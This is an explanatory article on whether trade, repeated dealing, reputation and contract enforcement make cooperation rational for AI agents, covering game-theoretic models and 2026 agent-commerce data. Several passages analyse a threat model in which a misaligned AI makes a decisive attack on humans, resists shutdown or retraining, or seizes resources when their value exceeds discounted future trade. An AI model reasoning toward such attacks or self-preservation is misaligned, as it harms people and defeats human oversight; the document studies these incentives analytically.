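# Cooperation and conflict among AI agents in markets: when repeated exchange makes peace the rational choice

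## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Researchers in game theory, law and AI safety study whether AI systems that trade, make contracts and hold property would gain more from cooperating with the parties they deal with than from cheating, robbing or disabling them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps toward a goal. To book a flight, for example, it searches for flights, compares fares and pays. Trade can give an agent a reason to keep the peace because each side receives something it values more than what it gives up. Economists call this surplus the gains from trade. A party that cheats may gain more today, but it risks losing the gains from later deals.

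The answer may depend on who deals with whom. Agents can be honest with one another and still fail the customers they act for. Sellers' agents can avoid conflict among themselves by keeping prices high, at buyers' expense. AI safety researchers worry most about the relation between humanity and misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers or users do not want. An argument for peace between one pair of parties needs further support before it can be applied to another pair.

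### Origin of the idea

The belief that trade makes people more peaceful goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French political philosopher Montesquieu held that commerce makes manners gentler. He also held that its natural effect is peace between nations, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. But he thought commerce does not unite individuals in the same way, and that where the commercial spirit rules, people do even small acts of humanity for money.

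The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar thought to machines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). A person forced to emigrate, he argued, would want a country where they could prosper and the law kept theft and violence in check, and would care much less about how the inhabitants answered a survey of values. Hanson thought people should judge future robots in the same way, because what robots want matters little if they get it by trade under a law that both sides accept. One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objected that an AI which wanted people to have what they want would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein turned the idea into a legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They want to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property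 and sue for harm, and argue that people and AI systems would then expect more from trading than from fighting.

### Breach, predation and decisive attack

"Conflict" covers acts that differ in whether the victim can respond, and the later arguments turn on that difference.

Breach is failing to perform one's side of a deal, as when a seller takes the money and ships nothing, or a buyer receives the goods and does not pay. The victim loses the value of one bargain but can still refuse to deal again, warn others or go to court.

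Predation is taking from another party by theft, fraud or force while leaving it in existence. The victim can respond here too, though often less well, because it may not know who took its property or may have lost the means to strike back.

A successful decisive attack leaves the other party permanently unable to trade or retaliate. Salib and Goldstein build their model on this. Once one side attacks, the survivor takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed and the game ends, whereas an ordinary sale leaves both parties able to trade again. They define an attack broadly. A human attack on an AI system includes shutting it down or retraining it to have other goals, and an AI attack includes any strategy that stops humans from pursuing theirs. They also argue that an attacker has reason to make the attack decisive, because a system that killed only the chief executive who tried to switch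 it off would face reprisal from a much larger coalition.

The threat of punishment can therefore deter breach, but it deters predation less reliably and cannot deter an attacker that is sure of success. Such an attacker still loses all future trade with the party it destroys. Whether that loss is large enough to deter it is a separate question from whether cheats get caught.

### The goods game

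Salib and Goldstein use an example they call the goods game to show how an exchange can fail even though both sides would gain from it. A buyer decides whether to pay and a seller decides whether to deliver, and neither can force the other to do so. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff and the second is the seller's.

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
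| **Buyer does not pay** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, measured by that player's own goals. It can stand for money, computing time or anything else the player wants, and it includes any distaste the player has for cheating. If neither side delivers, the seller keeps goods she hardly values, the buyer keeps her money, and each gets a payoff of 1. If they trade, the buyer gets goods she values at 6 and pays 3 for them, so each gets a payoff of 3. The exchange alone raises the total from 2 to 6.

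If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 3 by paying and 5 by keeping her money. If the seller does not deliver, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by keeping her money. Refusing to pay is therefore the buyer's best choice whatever the seller does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The seller faces the same numbers, so refusing to deliver is her dominant strategy, and both end up with 1.

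That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. A buyer who switched to paying, for example, would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 3 to 5 by cheating. In a game of this kind, called a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The exact figures do not matter as long as cheating an honest partner scores highest, followed by honest exchange, then no exchange, then being cheated.

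Promises cannot make a single exchange work, because a promise that nobody can enforce does not change the payoffs. Taking turns does not work either. If the buyer pays first, the seller gets 3 for delivering and 5 for keeping both the goods and the money, so she keeps both. The buyer foresees this and never pays. Salib and Goldstein add that parties who expect this outcome will not even bargain, so it is easy to overlook the loss of the four units of value that the trade would have created. Swapping cash for goods at the same moment solves the problem in some cases, but it is impossible when one side has to perform first, as when a traveller pays in March for a flight in June.

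The game changes if cheating an honest partner brings 2 instead of 5, as might happen when two firms each agree to build half of a machine and half a machine is worth little. Honesty is now the best reply to honesty, since it brings 3 rather than 2, but cheating is still the best reply to cheating, since it brings 1 rather than 0. Mutual honesty and mutual cheating are therefore both Nash equilibria. A game like this, in which each player does best to cooperate only if the other does, is called an assurance game or stag hunt. With these figures, a player should cooperate if she thinks her partner is more than 50% likely to do so.

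Well-founded trust is therefore enough for peace in an assurance game, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is certain of her partner's honesty gains most by exploiting it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model relations between humans and AI systems as an assurance game, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is harder to solve. Repeated dealing and enforceable contracts can each change how much a player gains by cheating, and most of the case for peace through trade depends on them.

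### How AI agents trade in late 2026

Real purchases by AI agents seldom resemble the bare goods game, because payment companies and shops add safeguards. They are also still few. The consultancy Bain put agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, consumers placed agent orders worth about $20 million through Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), relaying The New York Times, compared that with the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. But daily agent spending through Link rose almost eighty-fold between early September and mid-November, according to Inc. Russia (2026), though Stripe did not publish the amounts. Travel made up more than 40%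 of the spending in the latest week and physical goods about a third.

Agents also make many tiny payments. *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, from the cryptocurrency news site COINTURK, cites a count by the data firm Allium of 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026. They totaled $3.7 million, or about five cents each.

Retailers run assistants such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky. According to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*, these guide customers and help them after a sale, but the customer still approves the purchase. In consumer retail, two agents still rarely settle a price and close the deal between themselves.

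The money belongs to the user. OpenAI entered the business in September 2025, when *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout, which lets users buy from American sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy inside a chat. Stripe, which developed the underlying protocol with OpenAI, stressed that merchants would keep full control over what they sell and how they fulfil orders. OpenAI later shifted toward merchants' own applications, then launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026).

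The wallet gives the agent little freedom to spend on its own. The user saves a card once, then reviews the items and total before each purchase and approves them with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, called a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that OpenAI expects to eventually let users delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set in advance.

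Other firms already plan for looser control. Walmart announced in October that each agent would get its own profile on the customer's account. The customer approves every purchase by default but can let the agent spend up to a cap, such as $50 or $200, and Walmart will block agents that break its rules. The Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), which describes the scheme, also reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse. A Stripe feature described by COINTURK comes closest to giving an agent its own money, though the user still supplies it. American users can assign a shopping agent called Instinct a budget in a dollar-pegged digital currency.

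The contract is also the customer's. The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut* reproduces OpenAI's description of Instant Checkout, which compares ChatGPT to a personal shopper who passes information between user and merchant, while the merchant remains the seller of record. Customers using the newer wallet likewise "transact directly with businesses" and keep their card protections for eligible disputes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported in June that Visa remains responsible for fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds under its arrangement with OpenAI. A cheated buyer can therefore respond to a breach much as she could if she had placed the order herself.

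Responsibility for an agent's own mistakes is less settled. Inc. Russia reports that Wells Fargo introduced terms, effective 24 November 2026, that make users answerable for the agents they authorise, and that JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials. Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. In a test by Visa, 22 agents each made 15 purchases, and iProUP reports that only 57% ended in a product that suited the user's needs. A customer left with an unsuitable product is worse off even if the seller kept its side of the deal. Shoppers seem aware of the risk. Only 6% would let an agent make a purchase on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales*.

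### Agents with a principal and agents without one

Each of these shopping agents has a principal, the person or firm it acts for. The players in the goods game are therefore the customer and the shop, and they receive the payoffs. If a shopping agent cheats a seller, the customer keeps the gain and may face a dispute afterwards.

The number of decisions that an agent makes for itself also matters. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, discuss trading algorithms on financial exchanges. The algorithms interact in huge numbers and pursue profit, but they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so Lee and colleagues regard the result as a society of the firms that run them. An agent that reasons its way to a tactic nobody programmed is different, even if it works for a customer, because it may act in ways the customer would not have chosen.

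An AI system that trades for itself is still hypothetical. It would hold resources for its own goals and would be worse off if a trading partner walked away. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that invents a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. They point out that under present law an AI system is its maker's property and cannot make an enforceable contract. The other party could take the vaccine and withhold the computing time without penalty, and even if it handed the time over, the system's owner could confiscate it. The system is therefore in the position of the seller in the one-shot goods game, who has no court to turn to if the buyer does not pay.

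## How repeated dealing can make honesty pay

A seller who can't take a buyer to court for not paying can still refuse to deal with her again. That threat has no force in a one-off exchange, but if the two expect to trade again, a buyer who doesn't pay today may lose the goods she would have bought later. Whether she pays depends on how much those later deals are worth to her now.

### The threshold for honesty

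Game theorists measure how much future payoffs matter to a player with the discount factor, δ, which is the present value of one unit of payoff due next round. It is a number between 0 and 1 that combines impatience with the chance that dealings end. For example, a buyer who values next round's payoff at 95% of the same payoff today, and sees an 80% chance of a next round, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

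Suppose the buyer and the seller play the goods game in every round. Each trades honestly until the other cheats, and then never trades with her again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A buyer who always pays gets 3 in every round, which is worth this much today:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A buyer who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

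3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The seller has the same payoffs, so the same threshold applies. The threat is believable because mutual refusal is an equilibrium of the single exchange, so neither party gains by backing down alone.

The same steps work for other payoffs. Let T be the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R the payoff from honest trade and P the payoff when neither side performs. Cheating brings an extra T − R once and costs R − P in every later round, so honesty pays if

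δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A single large temptation raises the threshold. If one unusually large order let the buyer gain 10 by not paying, while later orders stayed at their usual size, she would need a δ of at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

If δ is below 1/2, no harsher threat can sustain honest trade in every round, because a party can always secure 1 by refusing to perform. A less efficient arrangement, in which the parties take turns, can work at a lower δ. Suppose the seller delivers without payment in one round, the buyer pays without delivery in the next, and they keep alternating. Each party then alternates between 5 and 0, averaging about 2.5 instead of 3, but the party due to get 0 will comply as long as δ is at least 1/4.

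Each party has to meet its own threshold. Suppose the terms of trade favour the buyer, so that honest trade brings her 4 and the seller only 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. The buyer's threshold falls to 1/4 and the seller's rises to 3/4. If both have a δ of 0.6, the buyer would stay honest, but the seller would do better to take the money and deliver nothing. The buyer foresees this and does not pay. The same two people would have traded under an even split, so a party that demands too large a share can lose the trade.

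If the parties differ in patience, the more patient one can keep the other honest by accepting a smaller share of the gains. A seller with a δ of 0.3 stays honest only if each trade brings her at least 3.8 of the 6 units. That leaves 2.2 for the buyer, who stays honest if her own δ is at least 0.7. In this game, some division of the gains keeps both parties honest whenever their discount factors add up to 1 or more.

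### What the folk theorem proves

The goods game illustrates a more general result called the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future.

A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she responds as well as she can. In the goods game it is 1. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the game's outcomes over time. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing her own strategy after any history of play, including one in which somebody has already cheated. Such an equilibrium cannot rest on a threat that a player would not carry out.

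The theorem for two players applies to any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than her reservation value. For every δ below 1 but close enough to it, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those average payoffs. The basic version assumes that players see each other's past choices and can use a public random draw to coordinate their actions.

The punishment in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof is milder than grim trigger. After a breach, both players keep each other's payoffs low for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original arrangement. If either player departs from the punishment, the punishment starts again. In the goods game, this means the players stop trading for a while.

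With three or more players, the theorem also requires the set of payoffs above the reservation values to have as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to reward those who punish without also rewarding the culprit. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample in which three players always receive identical payoffs, so anyone who punishes another player hurts herself just as much.

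The theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but does not guarantee that they will. Cheating in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated goods game at any δ, just as cheating is in a single exchange.

Repeated dealing can also sustain very unequal bargains. Suppose the seller delivers in every round but the buyer pays only in every other one. The buyer averages about 4 and the seller about 1.5. If any departure ends trade for good, both will keep to this arrangement once δ reaches roughly 0.85. The seller accepts it because she would get only 1 per round without trade. If the players are still more patient, there are equilibria in which the seller averages barely more than 1 and the buyer gets nearly all the gains from trade.

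The theorem also takes for granted that the injured party is still there to respond, which a successful decisive attack would prevent.

### What people do in the laboratory

Since theory allows so many outcomes, economists have tested which ones people reach. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the draft of a survey they published in 2018. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round of a repeated game, the game continued with a fixed probability that everyone knew, which serves as δ. When a game ended, participants started another with a new partner. Papers co-authored by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both supplied 73% of the participants, but the two report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

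People cooperated more when the prospect of future rounds could sustain cooperation, and the difference grew with practice. In their first repeated game, 51% opened by cooperating where cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 34% where it could not. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. The gap grew because fewer people cooperated where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found the same decline in its own experiments.

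The effect also grew with experience. In the survey's estimates for one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increases cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in the first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

Still, about half of experienced players opened by cheating even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. One reason is that the threshold formula assumes the partner will be honest, and a real player cannot be sure of that. The table gives the present value of all of a player's payoffs in the goods game when δ is 0.75 and each player either follows grim trigger or always cheats.

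| | Partner honest until cheated | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest until cheated** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always cheat** | 8 | 4 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With these numbers, honesty pays if the partner has at least a 20% chance of being honest. This threshold falls as δ rises, from 100% at a δ of 0.5 to 50% at 0.6 and about 6% at 0.9.

Economists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the goods game, this requires a δ of at least 0.6. Risk dominance predicts behaviour better than whether cooperation is a possible equilibrium, though not perfectly. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that in the fifteenth game, 63% of players opened by cooperating where cooperation was risk dominant, against 20% where it was not. Where cooperation was a possible equilibrium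 but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. A δ only just high enough to make cooperation a possible equilibrium is therefore unlikely to produce much honest trade, at least among people.

Players also learned from their partners. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner if their last partner had opened that way. Three strategies accounted for most of the play: always cheating, grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move.

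Players seem to have cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Generosity in other games did not predict who would cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and players most often said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. This makes the results somewhat more relevant to AI agents, since such cooperation does not appear to require human kindness. But an AI agent may form different expectations of its partners, and cooperation in the experiments depended heavily on those expectations.

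### A known last round

Cooperation can collapse if both parties know when their dealings will end. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on exactly ten orders, one per round. In the tenth round there is no future trade to lose, so each does best to cheat, as in the one-shot game. Both know in the ninth round that the tenth will fail whatever they do, so honesty earns no reward and each cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the parties never trade. Reasoning from the last round back to the first is called backward induction.

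If both sides know how many orders a contract covers, repetition does not sustain cooperation, whether that number is ten or ten thousand. Salib and Goldstein accept that the cooperative equilibrium in their own model needs an indefinite number of rounds, which they think is a plausible assumption for dealings between people and AI systems.

When people in laboratory experiments know how long a game will last, they often cooperate early and stop near the end. They seldom reason all the way back from the last round to the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an analysis of many such experiments, which found that cooperation always fell close to zero in the last round but did not collapse in this way in games that ended at random. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of known length with ones that ended at random after the same average number of rounds,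 and found more cooperation with the random ending. But a similar comparison using contributions to a public good found no such difference in overall cooperation.

A little uncertainty about the other party can explain why people start out honest. Suppose each party thinks there is a 5% chance that her partner is the honest type, who trades fairly until someone cheats her. Cheating such a partner would forfeit all the remaining good trades. By the reasoning in one of Fudenberg and Maskin's proofs, and ignoring discounting, honesty is then worth the risk in the goods game whenever at least 50 rounds are left. So even a party who is not the honest type gains by trading fairly until the end is near.

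However, Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that, in a long enough game, different kinds of small doubt about an opponent can support practically any of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Doubt therefore favours honesty only if it is of the right kind. For example, a trader who suspects that her partner might always cheat has no similar reason to start out honest.

### Mistakes and hidden actions

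The analysis so far assumes that each party can see exactly what the other did. In practice, a parcel can go missing even though the seller sent it, and the buyer may be unable to tell an accident from a theft. Grim trigger performs badly here because the first accident ends trade for good.

Suppose honest dealing is mistaken for a breach in 5% of rounds, and both parties have a δ of 0.95. Under grim trigger, trade lasts about 20 rounds on average, and the value of the relationship to each party falls from an average of 3 per round to about 2.0. If the parties instead suspend trade for two rounds after each apparent breach and then start afresh, the average is about 2.8. Cheating is still unprofitable, because a party loses more from the two suspended rounds than it gains by cheating. If the suspension lasted only one round, a party could profit by cheating and sitting out the penalty, so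 two rounds is the best punishment in this example because it is the shortest that still deters cheating.

Tit-for-tat is forgiving in a sense, but it handles accidents poorly when both sides use it. One lost parcel leads the buyer to withhold payment in the next round. The seller then withholds delivery in the round after that, and the two can keep punishing each other in turn until another accident breaks the cycle.

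The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem among firms in 1984. In their model, as Dal Bó and Fréchette describe it, firms cannot see how much their rivals produce, only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much, or only that customers are buying less. The firms must sometimes punish one another even when they understand that nobody has cheated, because if they never punished a low price, a firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

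How much cooperation survives depends partly on whether players can tell who cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the folk theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal of what others did. Their main condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of outcomes. If a machine that two firms build together fails equally often whichever firm skimps, nobody can tell from the failures which firm to punish. But if one firm's skimping tends to crack the casing and the other's tends to burn out the motor, the pattern of failures over time shows who is at fault, even though any single failure could be bad luck.

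People seem to understand why forgiveness helps. In one experiment, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability one in eight, and both players saw only the resulting choices. Participants still cooperated about as often as one would expect with perfect information. Across the studies in the survey, the share of strategies that were complex and either slow to punish or willing to forgive rose from about 15% under perfect information to 51% with a noisy public signal. These shares are averages over a handful of experiments with different payoffs, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

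Noise still reduced cooperation in some settings. In one experiment, two partners could see only whether their joint project had succeeded. Many cooperated at first, but far fewer pairs were still cooperating in the last round. In another experiment, cooperation and earnings fell as the signal became noisier.

### What sets an AI agent's patience

A shopping agent's customer receives the payoffs, so the δ that matters is mostly the customer's. A customer who will never return to a shop has little to lose by cheating it, no matter how long her agent's software stays in use. If the customer and the shop expect to do business for years, replacing the agent with a newer model doesn't necessarily change either side's incentives.

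The agent still has to take those incentives into account when it chooses. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents built on language models and gives each its own discount factor. He argues that we should not expect an agent to sustain cooperation that depends on later payoffs if it only predicts its partner's next move and picks the best reply for that round. It will tend toward an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is mutual cheating in the goods game. Such an agent acts as if its discount factor were 0, even if its customer is patient.

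Agents that infer their partner's whole strategy and compare long-term plans do better in Kang's analysis. Under his assumptions, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But permanent cheating is also an equilibrium, so reaching one does not guarantee honest trade.

#### Speed of dealing

AI agents can deal with each other far more often than people can, which tends to raise δ because the next payoff comes sooner and is discounted less. An agent that values a payoff a year away at half its present worth has a δ of 0.5 if it trades once a year, just reaching the threshold in the goods game. If it trades once a week, its δ is about 0.987.

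Speed helps much less if breaches take time to discover. Suppose an agent that cheats can collect 5 per round for L rounds before its partner notices and stops trading. The condition for honesty becomes δ^L ≥ 1/2, where δ^L is the present value of one unit of payoff due L rounds from now. An agent that trades a thousand times a day with a partner who checks the accounts once a month could cheat some 30,000 times before the partner notices. The incentive to stay honest therefore depends on how long the partner takes to respond, and trading faster without checking faster gives no extra protection.

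Faster exchange also doesn't make another exchange more likely when dealings end after a certain amount of business rather than a certain amount of time. If two agents have a 50% chance of finishing their joint task after each exchange, δ cannot exceed 0.5, however fast they deal.

#### Replacement and retraining

An AI system that pursued goals of its own would have to consider how long it was likely to last. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies routinely replace old versions of their software. Companies also have strong reasons to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals diverge from theirs. If such a system expects a 50% chance of replacement before the next deal, its δ is at most 0.5 even if it is perfectly patient. An announced retirement date could be worse, because both sides would know which round was the last and cooperation could unravel from there.

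Retraining can have the same effect even if the system keeps running. A system that expects its owner to give it different goals next month has little reason to protect next month's trade. A successor that kept the same goals and inherited the same business would restore the incentive. Policies meant to keep AI systems under control may therefore weaken the incentive to be honest, because a system that is easier to replace has less to lose by cheating. This limits how much repeated trade can achieve on its own, but it is not a reason to leave a dangerous system in place.

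#### Copies that share a goal

Two copies of a system that want exactly the same result have no reason to cheat each other. If both care only about the total payoff in the goods game, an exchange is worth 6 to each of them if both are honest, 5 if only one cheats, and 2 if both cheat. Honesty is then the best choice whatever the other does, even in a single exchange.

This depends on the agents sharing a goal, which running the same code does not guarantee. Two identical agents are still in a prisoner's dilemma if each is trying to make money for its own customer.

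Copies can also give an AI agent a reason to value future dealings with outsiders beyond its own shutdown, since other copies may carry on pursuing the same goal. But this makes honesty more attractive only if outsiders can recognise which copies belong together and punish the whole group when one cheats. If a supplier refuses to deal with a copy that cheated it but accepts the next one, the group keeps the gain and loses almost nothing.

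#### Goals that do not discount the future

People usually prefer a benefit now to the same benefit in ten years. An AI system might have no such preference. If it wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, for example, it might not care when it proved them. Its δ would then equal the chance that dealings continue, which could still be low.

Discounting can undermine the claim that enough small trades will eventually outweigh any single gain from conflict. Salib and Goldstein leave it out of their simple model and suggest that adding it would, in general, only increase the number of trades required. That is true if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. But at a δ of 0.9, honest trade that brings 3 in every round is worth at most 30 today, however many rounds follow. A system that could seize something worth 31 would gain by doing so, even if it lost all later trade.

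## Trade between strangers: reputation, identity and binding promises

The threshold for honesty in repeated dealing applies when the same two parties keep meeting, but most buyers and sellers in a large market seldom do. A seller who trades every day but never with the same buyer twice still has a reason to be honest if later buyers refuse to deal with anyone who cheated earlier ones. For this to work, the later buyers have to hear about the cheating and recognise the seller.

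### How a community can punish a cheat

Suppose traders play the goods game with a new partner each round and everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed that honesty can then be an equilibrium however rarely any two traders meet. In their scheme, a trader who cheats an honest partner must perform as promised in the next round while her new partner cheats her. She then returns to good standing.

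In the goods game, cheating gives her 5 and then 0, while honesty gives her 3 both times. She therefore does at least as well by being honest if δ is 2/3 or more. Here δ reflects how soon and how surely she will trade with anyone in the community, rather than with one partner.

The new partner has a reason to punish someone who never harmed her, because the punishment is to take his goods without paying, which earns her 5 instead of 3. Some punishments lose the punisher money, such as a boycott that means giving up a profitable sale. A trader who fails to carry out such a punishment is punished next.

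For this, traders need to know more than what a partner did last round. A partner who delivered nothing may have cheated an honest buyer or may have been punishing a cheat, and traders can tell which only from the record of earlier rounds.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each trader knows only what has happened in her own trades. Each trader is honest until somebody cheats her, and from then on she cheats everyone she meets. Her victims do the same, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the trader who started it. In a community of 1,000 with random pairings, more than half would be cheating after ten rounds.

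This kind of contagion is a poor basis for a large market. The original cheater can exploit many more honest partners before the punishment reaches her. A victim may also prefer to accept her loss, because cheating other strangers would hasten the collapse of trade that still benefits her. And a single mistake can destroy honest trade for everyone.

Later work disagrees about how serious that last problem is. Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) describes contagious punishments that survive a little noise without requiring extreme patience. But Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) points out that this result assumes mistakes become vanishingly rare before the group grows large. It reports that anonymous players can sustain essentially no cooperation when the group is big enough for someone to make a mistake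 in almost every round.

*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) also shows that cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups when some players never cooperate, under a technical assumption about how many such players there might be. Letting players identify their partners helps little, since cooperation still fails if the group is so large relative to the players' patience, δ, that (1 − δ)√N grows without limit, where N is the number of players. If a group became a hundred times larger, δ would have to increase from 0.9 to 0.99 to keep that quantity from rising. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but traders then lose some of the gains from dealing more widely.

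Reliable records make the problem easier. Kandori also proved a folk theorem showing that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each trader carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with her behaviour according to fixed rules. A trader can check her partner's label instead of a full history, though she has to trust whoever keeps it up to date.

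The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. An agent could keep part of the proceeds and blame a poor market. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the merchants kept agents honest by writing to one another about the agents' conduct and refusing, as a group, to employ anyone who had cheated a member. In his account, the prospect of work from the whole group was worth more to an agent than the proceeds of one cargo.

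Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* cites these arrangements as a prominent example of community enforcement, although historians dispute how much the traders also relied on courts. The merchants had to know who belonged to the group and hear promptly about misconduct, which is easier in a close-knit group than in an open market.

### A judge who keeps records

Milgrom and colleagues wanted to know how trade could work among people who had no such network. Their model draws on the law merchant, the commercial code that private judges applied in medieval Europe. The judge in the model cannot seize property or imprison anyone, but he keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Each exchange has five steps:

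1. Each trader can pay the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, or refuse to.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if she consulted the judge beforehand.
4. The judge, who in the basic model makes no mistakes, orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge permanently records any refusal.

Traders then refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. In the goods game, suppose consulting the judge costs 0.5 and the damages are 2. A cheat who pays the damages keeps 3 of her 5, no more than she would get from honest trade. A cheat who refuses to pay gets 1 in every later round instead of 2.5, which is 3 less the judge's fee. Paying is the better choice if her later losses, worth 1.5δ/(1 − δ), are at least the 2 she owes, which requires a δ of about 0.57 or more.

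The damages must be high enough that cheating is unprofitable and victims bother to complain, but low enough that the cheat will pay them rather than abandon the market.

The system can work even when using it is expensive and cheating is tempting. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings seven times the profit of honest trade. Consulting the judge costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times the honest profit, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. Honesty is still an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9.

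Traders need only know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment. They have a reason to check because they can complain only if they have first consulted the judge. Without this rule, each trader would be tempted to save the fee and leave the checking to others.

The judge may be dishonest and threaten to report a false debt unless a trader pays him. Milgrom and colleagues show that such extortion can fail if traders expect that paying once will bring further demands, because they then refuse to pay and the judge loses their fees. It appears harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real debt. An online marketplace that collects commissions from the sellers it rates may face a similar temptation.

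The model was partly inspired by the Champagne fairs, which dominated European trade for much of the thirteenth century. But Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there, so the fairs may not show that private records were enough. The theoretical argument still holds without the fairs, though they were its best-known historical example.

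Milgrom and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not explain how news of cheating passed from one trading centre to another. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and keep her good standing at the Champagne fairs. An AI agent could likewise cheat in one marketplace and keep selling in another if the two do not share records.

### When a new name is cheap

A record of bad behaviour is useful only if a cheat cannot escape it by changing names. Suppose a seller can buy a new name at a price c immediately after cheating, and buyers trust new names as much as established ones. If she cheats and changes her name every round, she earns 5 − c per round, compared with 3 from honesty. Cheating is therefore more profitable whenever c is less than 2, the extra amount she gains by cheating an honest partner.

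If a new name costs 0.5, for example, she nets 4.5 per round. Her patience makes no difference, because each new name carries no record of her cheating. The price needed to deter her also depends on the size of the order. If cheating on one large order brings her 10, a new name would have to cost at least 7.

Buyers who understand this will distrust newcomers. Suppose they require every new seller to deliver her first order without payment. A seller who cheats and changes her name now gets 5 from cheating and 0 from her next sale, so she does at least as well by staying honest if δ is at least 2/3. But an honest newcomer also gets 0 instead of 3 in her first sale, while the buyer gets 5 instead of 3, so together they are worse off by 1.

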